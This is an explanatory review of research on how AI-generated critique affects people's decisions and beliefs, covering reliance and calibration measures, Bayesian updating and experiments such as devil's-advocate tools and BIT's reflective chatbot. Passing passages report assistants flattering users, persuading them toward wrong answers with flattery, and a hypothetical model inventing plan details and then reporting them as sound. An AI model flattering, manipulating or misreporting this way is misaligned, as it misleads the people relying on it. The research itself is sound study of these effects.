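# Effects of AI critique on human decisions and beliefs

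## What AI critique is and how its effects are measured

AI critique is output from an artificial intelligence system that objects to, questions or argues against a person's choice, plan or belief. Most of it now comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will produce objections to almost anything on request. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study whether reading these objections improves people's decisions and brings their beliefs closer to the truth. The work builds on older research into human advisers, including the devil's advocate, a critic assigned to argue against a position whether or not it is right.

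Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot to find weaknesses in her plan to open a second shop. It replies that the plan has no hiring schedule and that the new shop will draw its customers from the old one. The first objection is correct, but the second, stated just as confidently, is wrong because the two neighbourhoods hardly overlap. She may add a schedule and go ahead, which is a better decision, or she may change nothing. She may also become more attached to the original plan after an evening of arguing with the chatbot, or drop a good idea because of the wrong objection. An observer who knows only that she changed the plan cannot tell whether the critique made her decision better or worse.

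People ask for AI critique partly because assistants built to be helpful can make weak plans feel stronger than they are, as *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns. It recommends having the model restate the plan in its strongest fair form before attacking it, or run a premortem, in which the model assumes that the plan has failed and explains why. The critique can still go wrong. For example, a model might invent a hiring schedule that the plan never included and then report that staffing is under control, so it approves a different plan from the one proposed.

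### Critique, recommendation, explanation and fact-checking

A recommendation names the option that the AI system rates best. An explanation gives reasons for the system's output. A critique argues against a position the person has already taken. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed three versions of a tool for sorting news stories into categories to reflect these differences. The recommender named a category and highlighted the words behind that choice. The analyser showed evidence for and against every category. The devil's advocate showed only evidence against the category the user had just picked, and pointed to an alternative.

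Fact-checking gives a verdict on a claim, regardless of who holds it. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants saw a claim with an AI verdict and a stated level of certainty, then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They didn't need to have a view beforehand. In practice, critique overlaps with other kinds of AI advice. A recommendation that contradicts someone's first answer works as an objection without an argument, so many of the measures for studying critique come from research on AI recommendations.

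Critics also differ in when they object. An honest critic objects only where the system's own assessment finds fault, so the objection itself is a sign that something may be wrong. An assigned critic objects regardless, so only the content of its argument is informative. The devil's advocate in the news task, for example, objected even when the AI's prediction matched the user's. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) used AI-written counterarguments prepared against both possible answers to two moral dilemmas, which meant that every participant met opposition. Participants learned only in the debriefing that the AI had not found their judgment incorrect.

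A reader who doesn't realize that an AI critic was assigned to object may take its objection as its actual verdict. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) proposes using language models as provocateurs to help people test their positions before a group discussion, but warns that people may defer to the model instead of evaluating its argument. Adopting the AI's verdict instead of forming one's own is called outsourced judgment.

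### What counts as a better decision

When a decision has a right answer, researchers usually measure decision quality by accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) argue for separating accuracy from reliance, which is whether people follow or override the AI. Accuracy can rise just because people follow a good system more often, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

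The answers that studies treat as correct are sometimes less certain than they appear. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested doctors on ear images, using the diagnosis that two specialists had independently agreed on as the correct answer. The team discarded every image on which the specialists disagreed, and those may well have been the hard ones.

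Many decisions have no answer key, but researchers can score them against expert ratings instead. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Before recruiting the physicians, they had five sepsis experts score every possible treatment for each case. Physicians without AI help chose a treatment the experts had rated optimal 47.1% of the time. In the arm of the study closest to critique, physicians saw a list of treatments to avoid and chose optimally 42.9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This method has a limitation. If all five experts share a mistaken habit, a critique that leads physicians to abandon it will lower the physicians' scores.

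Process measures record how people decide, such as how long they take, how many alternatives they consider, and what information they consult. They are easy to collect and easy to over-interpret. In the ear study, accuracy rose by 26 percentage points with AI support, but the median reading took three seconds either way, so reading time did not reflect the improvement.

The weakest substitute is self-report, in which participants rate how useful or trustworthy the AI was. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that such ratings do not show whether people relied on the AI when they should have. A person can trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Conversely, people may give a critique a poor rating because its objection was unwelcome, even if it saved them from a bad decision. None of these substitutes works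 for the moral dilemmas, where researchers can count changed answers but have no basis for scoring them as improvements.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibration

Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A common pair of formulas, which Ma and colleagues used among others, is:

- Overreliance = wrong final decisions when the AI is wrong ÷ all cases in which the AI is wrong
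- Underreliance = wrong final decisions when the AI is right ÷ all cases in which the AI is right

Researchers do not agree on these definitions. Raees and Papangelis list another formula for overreliance, which divides the number of correct first decisions that became wrong because of the advice by the number of cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same answer, and the person keeps it. This is overreliance under the first formula but is excluded from the second, reasonably, because the AI changed nothing. Two papers can therefore report very different percentages for the same behaviour.

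Overreliance and underreliance both need to be measured, because reducing one can increase the other. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran an experiment with 400 people who answered logic and estimation questions, read AI advice and answered again. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out. These changes reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalises the distinction between how often people follow the AI and how well they tell its good advice from its bad. Someone who becomes generally more suspicious follows the AI less often but is no better at telling which advice is good.

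Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The simplest measure is a gap:

Calibration gap = average stated confidence − share of decisions that are right

A person who reports 80% confidence on each of ten decisions and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence on some decisions can cancel out underconfidence on others in an average, so careful studies compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, matters for critique because an objection could help someone without changing their choice, by lowering their confidence in a doubtful answer.

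AI output can also raise people's confidence when it shouldn't. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI were correct about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Bo and colleagues found a milder effect: in some conditions, confidence rose more after people wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than after they handled it correctly. They measured confidence on a five-point scale, which can show whether confidence rose or fell but can't be compared directly with percentage accuracy.

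### The arithmetic of changed minds

For a choice between two options, three numbers determine whether critique raises accuracy. Initial accuracy, a, is the share of decisions that are right before the critique. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong decisions that become right after it. The harmful switch rate, h, is the share of initially right decisions that become wrong.

Suppose people make 100 decisions and get 80 right, so a = 0.8. Critique can help only with the 20 wrong decisions and can hurt only the 80 right ones. If c = 0.6, it repairs 12 of the 20. If h = 0.10, it spoils 8 of the 80. The score rises from 80 to 84. If h = 0.20, it spoils 16, and the score falls to 76. The break-even point comes where the losses equal the 12 repairs, at h = 12/80 = 0.15. In general:

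Change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ah

Setting this to zero and rearranging shows that there is a gain only if c/h exceeds a/(1 − a). The more accurate people are initially, the more readily they must abandon wrong answers relative to right ones. The table keeps c at 0.6.

| Initial accuracy | Change in accuracy if h = 0.10 | Break-even h | Ratio c/h needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +25 points | 0.60 | 1 |
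| 60% | +18 points | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 80% | +4 points | 0.15 | 4 |
| 90% | −3 points | 0.07 | 9 |
| 95% | −6.5 points | 0.03 | 19 |

Critique is riskier for people who are usually right, because they have few errors to fix and many correct decisions they could abandon. The same reactions to the same objections will therefore help a novice and harm an expert. With c = 0.6 and h = 0.10, the gain disappears once initial accuracy reaches about 86%.

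Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, derived this condition and tested it on five language models. The models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, and were then told that another assistant, described as a specialist, held the opposite view. Every model gave up its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, but none was selective enough, so accuracy fell in all five, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. The same arithmetic applies to human readers, but their rates have to come from experiments on humans.

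The ear study by Yi and colleagues shows the effect of initial accuracy in people, though its AI recommended diagnoses instead of criticising the doctors' own. Professors began at 78.7% accuracy. They corrected 48 of their 64 errors (75%) and changed 15 of their 236 right answers to wrong ones (6%), a gain of 11 points. Junior residents began at 54.4%, corrected 181 of their 228 errors (79%) and changed 20 of their 272 right answers to wrong ones (7%). They gained 32 points, though their rates were close to the professors'. The doctors chose among three diagnoses, but the formula still holds if c counts only changes from a wrong answer to the right one, not from one wrong answer to another.

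For a devil's advocate in a two-option choice, the rates c and h directly give the reliance measures. The critic always argues for the other option, so it is wrong exactly when the person is right. Overreliance therefore equals h, and underreliance equals 1 − c. In the example with c = 0.6 and h = 0.10, overreliance is 10% and underreliance is 40%. These equalities don't hold for an honest critic, but it has an advantage. If its assessments are any good, the choices it objects to are wrong more often than the rest, so the same c and h yield a better result.

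Only someone who starts with a right answer can make a harmful change, so a published percentage is comparable with h if its denominator includes only those cases. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026), 162 people with medical training or clinical experience answered exam questions, read an AI analysis and answered again. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Harmful changes made up 2.81% of all trials on average across the AI models. Among cases that started with a right answer, the share was 5.6% when the AI's own answer was correct and 10.3% when it was wrong.

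The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but a hospital may consider some worse than others. The values of c and h can also vary for the same critic. Experts may resist bad objections better than novices do, which would offset some of the risk in the table, but we would need to measure by how much.

### How experiments isolate the effect of critique

To calculate c and h, a researcher needs the person's first answer. Most studies therefore ask for a decision, show the AI output and ask again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. It suits critique because critique responds to a position someone has already taken. But Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to a first answer because they have recorded it, and that outside the laboratory people often see the AI's view before they have formed their own.

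A before-and-after comparison cannot show on its own that the critique caused the change. People also change their answers because they take a second look, learn as they go, or make mistakes. In the ear study, doctors read the images alone and then read them again with AI support three months later. Of the 46 right answers that became wrong, 33 were cases where the AI had agreed with the doctor's first diagnosis, and the authors attributed those changes to ordinary inconsistency between readings.

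The remedy is a control group that does the same task without the critique. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so the groups differ in skill, stubbornness and other traits only by chance. The effect of the critique is the change in the critique group minus the change in the control group. If accuracy rises by four points with critique and by three among people who just think again, the critique has added one point. Tang and Lin included this comparison in their test, with a branch in which the model reconsidered its answer without facing disagreement.

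*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized study of physicians, shows how much a control group can change the interpretation of a result. When the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%). In the control condition, the AI ran in the background and physicians never saw its output, yet they still matched its errors in 19 of 47 consultations (40.4%), since difficult cases mislead both doctors and AI. Without this comparison, the first figure would suggest heavy overreliance. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant. If the display had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time.

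Researchers who measure accuracy, confidence, time and trust in several groups will usually find a favourable difference somewhere. In a preregistered study, they file their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, so readers can check whether the headline result is the one they set out to test. Preregistration doesn't correct a bad measure or an unrepresentative sample.

Even a randomized, preregistered study can mislead if it counts only how many people changed their minds, as persuasion experiments often do, and not whether their beliefs became more accurate. Reports of backfire, in which an argument against a belief strengthens it compared with a control group that got no argument, can mislead in the same way, because the stronger belief may be true. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people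 discuss two-option questions in science, logic and probability with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When participants got no feedback on their results, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer.

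## How far a belief should move when a critic objects, and how far it does

How much an objection should change someone's mind depends on how often the critic objects to good plans as well as bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A plan with a 70% chance of success has odds of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. In odds form, the rule is:

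Odds after the objection = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Likelihood ratio = chance of an objection if the plan is good ÷ chance of an objection if the plan is bad

A ratio below 1 lowers confidence in the plan, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it where it was.

### Honest and assigned objections

Suppose a planner gives her plan a 70% chance of success and shows it to an honest critic, which objects only when it finds fault. She knows from experience that it objects to 95% of bad plans and 40% of good ones. If it objects to hers, the likelihood ratio for success is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. Her odds of success should then fall from 2.33 to 0.98, a probability of just under 50%.

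Counting plans gives the same answer. Of 200 plans like hers, 140 are good and 60 are bad. The critic objects to 56 of the good ones and 57 of the bad ones, so about half of the plans it objects to are good. It passes the other 84 good plans and 3 bad ones, so her confidence should rise to 97% if it doesn't object to her plan. Averaged over all 200 plans, her confidence stays at 70%. If she expects the critique to leave her less confident on average, she should lower her estimate before reading it.

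A devil's advocate objects to all 200 plans, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and the fact that it objected should not by itself move her from 70%. If she mistakes it for the honest critic, she will drop to 50% on every plan. If she also requires a 60% chance of success before going ahead, she will abandon all 200 plans, including the 140 that would have succeeded.

She can also make the opposite mistake and ignore everything the devil's advocate produces because someone told it to object. Say it points out that she has no staff for the opening month. She can check that. If 60% of bad plans have this gap and 20% of good ones do, finding it in her own plan gives a ratio of 1/3, and her confidence should fall to 44%. (If she already knew about the gap when she settled on 70%, nothing should change.)

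This calculation treats the staffing gap as if she had come across it by inspecting her plan for that one fault. A critic that searches for faults and reports the worst ones is a different kind of source. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the difference with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? The essay's answer is almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report:

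- If the speaker picked those three flips in advance, the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and it is 6%.
- If the speaker names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, it is 59%.

A chatbot told to list three weaknesses can find three in nearly any plan, so the list itself is little evidence against the plan, and the reader has to judge how serious each weakness is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests comparing the arguments with what a skilled advocate could produce if the evidence were evenly balanced. If a capable model can find nothing worse in a business plan than an optimistic parking estimate, the planner has some reason to be more confident in it.

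Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing any unwelcome argument on the grounds that the critic selected it. People annoyed by a criticism usually know the case for their own side already. They have no reason to suppose that the critic left out further points in their favour, so a true objection still counts against their view. Someone new to a question who has heard only one side has more reason to be suspicious, because the other side may have strong points they haven't heard.

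### Where updating can go wrong

People can ignore an objection or give it too much weight, and a critic's error rates show how serious either mistake would be. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports these rates for language models checking legal citations, some of which the researchers had corrupted. On one dataset, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort flagged 59.8% of the corrupted citations and 13.1% of the sound ones, so a bad citation was about 4.6 times as likely to be flagged. If one citation in ten is bad, a flagged one has a 34% chance of being bad. A lawyer who deletes every flagged citation will therefore be wrong about two times in three. Ignoring the flags is also a mistake, because a flagged citation is more than three times as likely to be bad as the average citation.

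These rates also change with the instructions. When the researchers gave the models extra instructions for checking citations against the cited page, the models caught more corrupted citations, but false alarms also rose, by between 1.0 and 24.7 percentage points. The models had become more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling corrupted citations from sound ones. A user who asks a chatbot to be harsh may likewise turn an honest critic into something closer to a devil's advocate, without knowing how much its criticism has changed.

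A report that raises no objections is just as hard to interpret. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and ran twelve AI reviewing systems on them. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A clean report is therefore mildly reassuring if it comes from GPT-5.5 but means very little if it comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single figure for a critic's reliability can also mislead, because GPT-5.5 caught 80% of the numerical errors but only 22% of the citation errors.

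People can learn how reliable a source is if they find out when it was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a chatbot argued for assigned answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not learn to tell the two apart. Someone planning a second bakery gets such feedback only after a year or so, if at all.

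Another mistake is to count one argument twice. If the planner's honest critic objects and a second, independent critic with the same error rates also objects, her confidence should fall from 50% to 29%. If the second critic always repeats the first, her confidence should stay at 50%. AI critics probably repeat each other more than human experts do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and human experts listed the limitations of papers on how microbes contribute to cancer. The experts tended to name different, complementary limitations, while the models' lists overlapped far more. A second chatbot's view may therefore add less than it seems to.

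The AI's evidence can also overlap with the reader's. In a 2023 study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, discussed in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as unrelated to what the radiologists had already seen. On average, the AI did not improve their performance.

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found that students who knew they had read only one side of a legal dispute still leaned toward that side. The students read summaries of six disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, voted for the plaintiff. The researchers repeatedly told students who had only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen more. Students who read the plaintiff's side predicted 12.3 votes on average and those who read the defendant's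 side predicted 9.5, while those who read both predicted 11.3. Students who read one side also gave narrower ranges for their predictions, so they were more confident, although their predictions were no more accurate and often less so.

In a later experiment with 149 students, Brenner and colleagues asked half of them to rate the strength of the missing side before predicting. This very small change shrank the gap between plaintiff-side and defendant-side readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing side as only slightly weaker than the one they had read, so their main failure was probably that they didn't think about it at all unless asked.

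The students' position closely resembles that of a person judging a consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single assigned answer. It less closely resembles that of someone whose own plan is under attack, because the students had no stake in the disputes and knew only what the experimenters gave them. A planner knows the case for her plan better than anyone and may lean toward it rather than toward the critic's argument.

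### What people do when an AI contradicts them

Kovach and colleagues measured belief updating directly, in a task without arguments. Each of 377 US residents saw 160 photographs of faces. For every face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, then saw an AI message, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the message.

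On average, people hardly moved when the AI confirmed a belief that was already extreme. Those at 90% or above who read "Over 21" shifted by less than one point. People moved much further when the AI contradicted an extreme belief. Participants who started at 10% or below rose from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after reading "Over 21", and those who started at an average of 97.6% fell to 77.6% after reading "Under 21". People with less extreme beliefs responded more weakly, and those who started just across the 50% mark from the AI's answer moved only about 8 points towards it.

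Bayes' rule prescribes nearly the reverse of how participants changed their beliefs. The AI displayed "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Seeing "Over 21" should therefore raise a 2.5% belief that someone was over 21 to only about 7%, and a 45% belief to 69%. By this standard, participants overreacted when they had been nearly certain and underreacted when they had been unsure.

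The researchers then fitted three models to the data:

- The quasi-Bayesian model is Bayes' rule with adjustable weights. It can shrink the influence of the AI's message or of the starting belief, and can add a general lean towards one answer.
- The contraction rule moves every belief a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical belief for that message. After "Over 21", the estimated target was 85% and the fraction was 30%.
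- Weighted inertial updating leaves a belief alone if it already fits the message. Otherwise it moves the belief part of the way, an estimated 56%, towards the nearest belief that does fit, which is 50%. A more flexible version also estimates where the cut-off lies.

The table uses the published estimates to apply each rule to three starting beliefs after the message "More likely Over 21". The participants' row uses the averages for people in the nearest range.

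| | From 2.5% | From 45% | From 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32% | about 53% | almost no change |
| Exact Bayes' rule | 7% | 69% | 99% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 97% |
| Contraction rule | 27% | 57% | 94% |
| Inertial, cut-off at 50% | 29% | 48% | no change |
| Inertial, estimated cut-off | 29% | 54% | no change |

The quasi-Bayesian model captured 42% of the predictable variation in average beliefs. The contraction rule and the basic inertial model, which has a single adjustable number, each captured 91%, and the flexible inertial model captured 95%. The quasi-Bayesian model still fitted 38% of participants better than the flexible inertial model did. Kovach and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit does not establish that people were actually following the rule.

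The large jumps were not necessarily irrational. Participants' first judgments fell on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many of those near-certain answers were probably overconfident, and a contradiction may have prompted a second look at the face. The Bayesian figures also assume that the AI's mistakes were unrelated to the participants', which is doubtful when both were judging the same photograph. Final accuracy is a clearer sign of a problem. It rose to 66.2% with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 76.3%, better than the final beliefs of 91% of participants.

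Not knowing how accurate the AI was doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers told half the participants how often it was right, both overall and for each age group, and this barely changed how they updated. But those who weren't told guessed on average that the AI was right 67% of the time, which was not far off, so there was little to correct. The same information might have more effect where people badly misjudge a critic.

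### Not moving and moving too little

Participants did not change their belief at all in 78.6% of cases, which those averages don't show. If people on average move half as far as they should, everyone may be making half the right adjustment, or half the people may be adjusting fully while the rest do nothing.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found such an average. Across 7,200 trials, their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. After each trial, participants saw whether it had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right next time. The study therefore measured beliefs about the AI's reliability, which a person needs in order to interpret an objection,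 rather than about the merits of any plan.

The Bayesian benchmark treats a starting belief as if it came from earlier observations. Someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, as if they had seen it get 7 of 10 answers right, should drop to 7/11, or 64%, after seeing one mistake. On average, participants moved about half as far as the benchmark. They also carried expectations from one task to the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed considerably between tasks. Participants whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher.

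In August 2026 the same three researchers reanalyzed these data in *The Belief Update Gate*. They found that 67.3% of the reported beliefs did not change after feedback. Across all the reports they could compare with the benchmark, people moved their beliefs 0.49 times as far as the benchmark required. Among reports that did change, the figure was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.08). A bigger surprise made a change more likely.

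Selecting only the reports that moved tends to push the figure up, so it doesn't show that people update like good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. The researchers present it as a description, not as an estimate of how people learn. People may also change their belief without moving the slider. By the tenth trial, one mistake should shift the 70% belief in the example by only 3.5 points, and plenty of people would not bother to report that.

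Still, rounding probably isn't the full explanation. Participants who never moved the slider in 30 trials saw feedback about as surprising as everyone else's. At the end of a task, their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. If some users of AI critique behave like this, a better-argued objection may have no effect on them until something prompts them to reconsider.

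### Objections that come with reasons

A four-word verdict on a face differs from a critique in ways that affect how to read all these numbers. Participants in the face experiment could only decide how far to trust the AI, because they could not check its reasoning, notice that it had misread the photograph, or recognise a point they had already considered. The AI also gave its verdict without responding to the person's answer, so nobody had to work out whether it was objecting honestly or because it had been told to. And people give up a guess about a stranger's age more easily than a business plan they have worked on for months.

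A critic's reasons can help people update correctly, because people can test them, or mislead people, because a fluent argument can make a false claim convincing. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants discuss a question with a chatbot and showed others only a line naming the supposedly correct answer. The conversations were substantially more persuasive. Participants who saw only the line were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. Those who talked with the chatbot were more likely to accept a true answer, but only if they had been very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in the conversations.

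## Experiments on individuals whose choices an AI challenges

Psychologists were testing ways to make people argue against their own views long before chatbots could challenge them. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases in judgment arise from the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants on how people take in new evidence about social issues and how they test a first impression of someone's personality. The researchers explicitly told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. For comparison, they asked some people simply to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

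In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did. This is probably because most people already think they are being fair, so the appeal gives them nothing to do, while considering the opposite gives them a specific task. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that it can help experts too. Those who listed arguments against an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it, were less influenced by the anchor.

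Participants in these studies had to come up with their own objections instead of receiving them from a critic, and that probably changes how people treat an objection. Edwards (1996) discusses why supporters and opponents of the death penalty each find their own side's arguments more convincing. One explanation is that people accept arguments that fit their beliefs at face value and scrutinize the ones that don't. Someone who thinks of a problem with her own plan may scrutinize the objection less, because she has no opponent to answer.

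However, people can only raise objections they know enough to think of. If the bakery owner has never hired anyone, being told to "consider the opposite" may not help her notice the missing hiring schedule, while a chatbot could point it out. But the chatbot can be wrong, and she may accept its verdict without checking. The experiments below test AI systems that supply objections and AI systems that only ask questions.

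### A devil's advocate that highlights words

Ma and colleagues ran an early test of objections supplied by AI. They recruited 140 people online to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task that people in a pilot study did with about 80% accuracy. Each participant picked a category, saw the output of one tool and then picked again. The tool was a recommender, an analyser of all three categories or a devil's advocate, and it used a classifier that was correct on either 90% or 65% of the items. These combinations made six groups of just over 20 people each.

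The devil's advocate challenged a person's choice by highlighting words in the item, without writing any arguments. The researchers used LIME, a method for explaining a classifier's output, to estimate how strongly each word in an item counted for or against each category. If someone filed a story about a film studio's merger under business, for example, the devil's advocate might highlight "film" and "actor" as evidence against that choice and mark entertainment as the alternative.

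With the 90% classifier, people who used the recommender had significantly higher final accuracy than people who used either of the other tools. With the 65% classifier, people who used the analyser had the highest final accuracy, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the devil's advocate.

It did reduce overreliance. With the weaker classifier, overreliance was lower with the devil's advocate than with the recommender, and with the stronger one it was lower than with the analyser. But it also increased underreliance. The formulas that Ma and colleagues used show how much each of these matters:

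Share of final decisions that are wrong = (share of cases the AI gets wrong × overreliance) + (share it gets right × underreliance)

With the 90% classifier, the AI was right on 18 of the 20 items and wrong on two, so a one-point rise in underreliance cancels out a nine-point fall in overreliance. With the 65% classifier, the AI was wrong on seven items, and a one-point rise cancels out a fall of slightly less than two points. A tool that makes people generally more doubtful therefore performs worst when the AI is accurate. The overreliance figure for the 90% classifier is also fragile because it is based on only two news items per person.

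The accuracy figure on the screen may have made matters worse. The researchers told participants that the model was 90% or 65% accurate, but this described the classifier's own predictions. The devil's advocate objected to every choice, so the figure did not apply to its objections. Someone who took "90% accurate" to mean that nine in ten objections were justified would abandon many right answers.

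Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. When the classifier was 90% accurate, they also found the devil's advocate more mentally demanding than the analyser. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may prefer affirmation to questioning, but participants might also dislike a tool that challenges four right answers for every wrong one.

The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the tools. Highlighting words is also a crude form of critique, so the results are better evidence about the effects of objecting to every answer than about the effects of the written arguments a current chatbot can produce.

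### Advice and questions on five problems

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to public policy, compared an AI that gives advice with one that asks questions. In August 2025, 3,793 adults in the UK and US answered five problems online. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups. These included one with no AI, one that could click to chat with "Pip" (an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash), and one that saw Pip's advice by default.

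The fourth group saw a reflective version of Pip, which was instructed to ask open-ended questions and not to provide solutions. BIT's sample questions included "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" and one inviting people to look at the problem from the opposite perspective, which is similar to what Lord and colleagues asked people to do in 1984.

Four of the problems tested for well-known biases. BIT wrote two versions of each, which differed in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, and measured how far the answers moved:

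- **Sunk cost.** A club organiser has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room free. Half the participants read that the organiser had already paid a non-refundable $300, and half read $30. The payment is gone either way, so the library is the better choice in both versions.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the route that makes 11% of drivers late instead of one that makes 15% late. The passenger either catches the flight or misses it. Participants then choose a route for the next trip.
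- **Anchoring.** Participants say whether the number of babies born in the US each day is above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000. They then estimate the true figure, which is about 9,900.
- **Decoy effect.** An online magazine subscription costs $59, and print plus online costs $125. Half the participants also see a pointless third option, print alone for $125.

The fifth problem was a pair of trolley dilemmas. One asks whether it is acceptable to divert a runaway train so that it kills one person instead of five, and the other asks whether it is acceptable to push someone off a bridge to stop the train. The table shows the gap in answers between the two versions of each problem, using BIT's results and regression estimates. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

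| Problem | No AI | Advice by default | Reflective AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: kept the hotel | 29 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
| Outcome bias: chose the slower-on-average route | 32 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Anchoring: median estimate | 24,000 births | 2,000 births* | 20,000 births |
| Decoy: chose the cheap subscription | 10 points | 30 points* | 17 points |
| Trolley: approved of sacrificing one person | 71 points | 67 points | 56 points* |

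Plain advice greatly reduced three of the four biases, while the reflective AI didn't significantly reduce any. The reflective AI's results also look slightly better in the table than they were, because a gap can shrink when people do worse on the easier version. In the sunk cost problem, just under 30% of people with the reflective AI kept the hotel after the small payment, compared with 23% of people without AI. After the large payment, the figures were 53% and 52%. The gap was slightly smaller with the reflective AI because more people chose the worse room after the small payment.

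The results for births were similar. Among people who saw the low anchor, the median estimate was about 600 without AI, 300 with the reflective AI and 8,800 with default advice. When giving default advice, Pip could supply a figure close to the truth. Questioning can't elicit that figure from someone who doesn't know it, and reflecting on a bad guess can make it worse.

The decoy result shows the danger of plain advice. Without the decoy, Pip sometimes treated the more expensive subscription as a pricing trick and steered people to the cheaper one. With the decoy, it correctly identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription as the "most logical choice". Each answer may have sounded reasonable to the person reading it, and only the comparison between groups shows that the advice was inconsistent and that people followed it. The reflective AI, which recommended nothing,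 did not significantly increase the decoy's effect.

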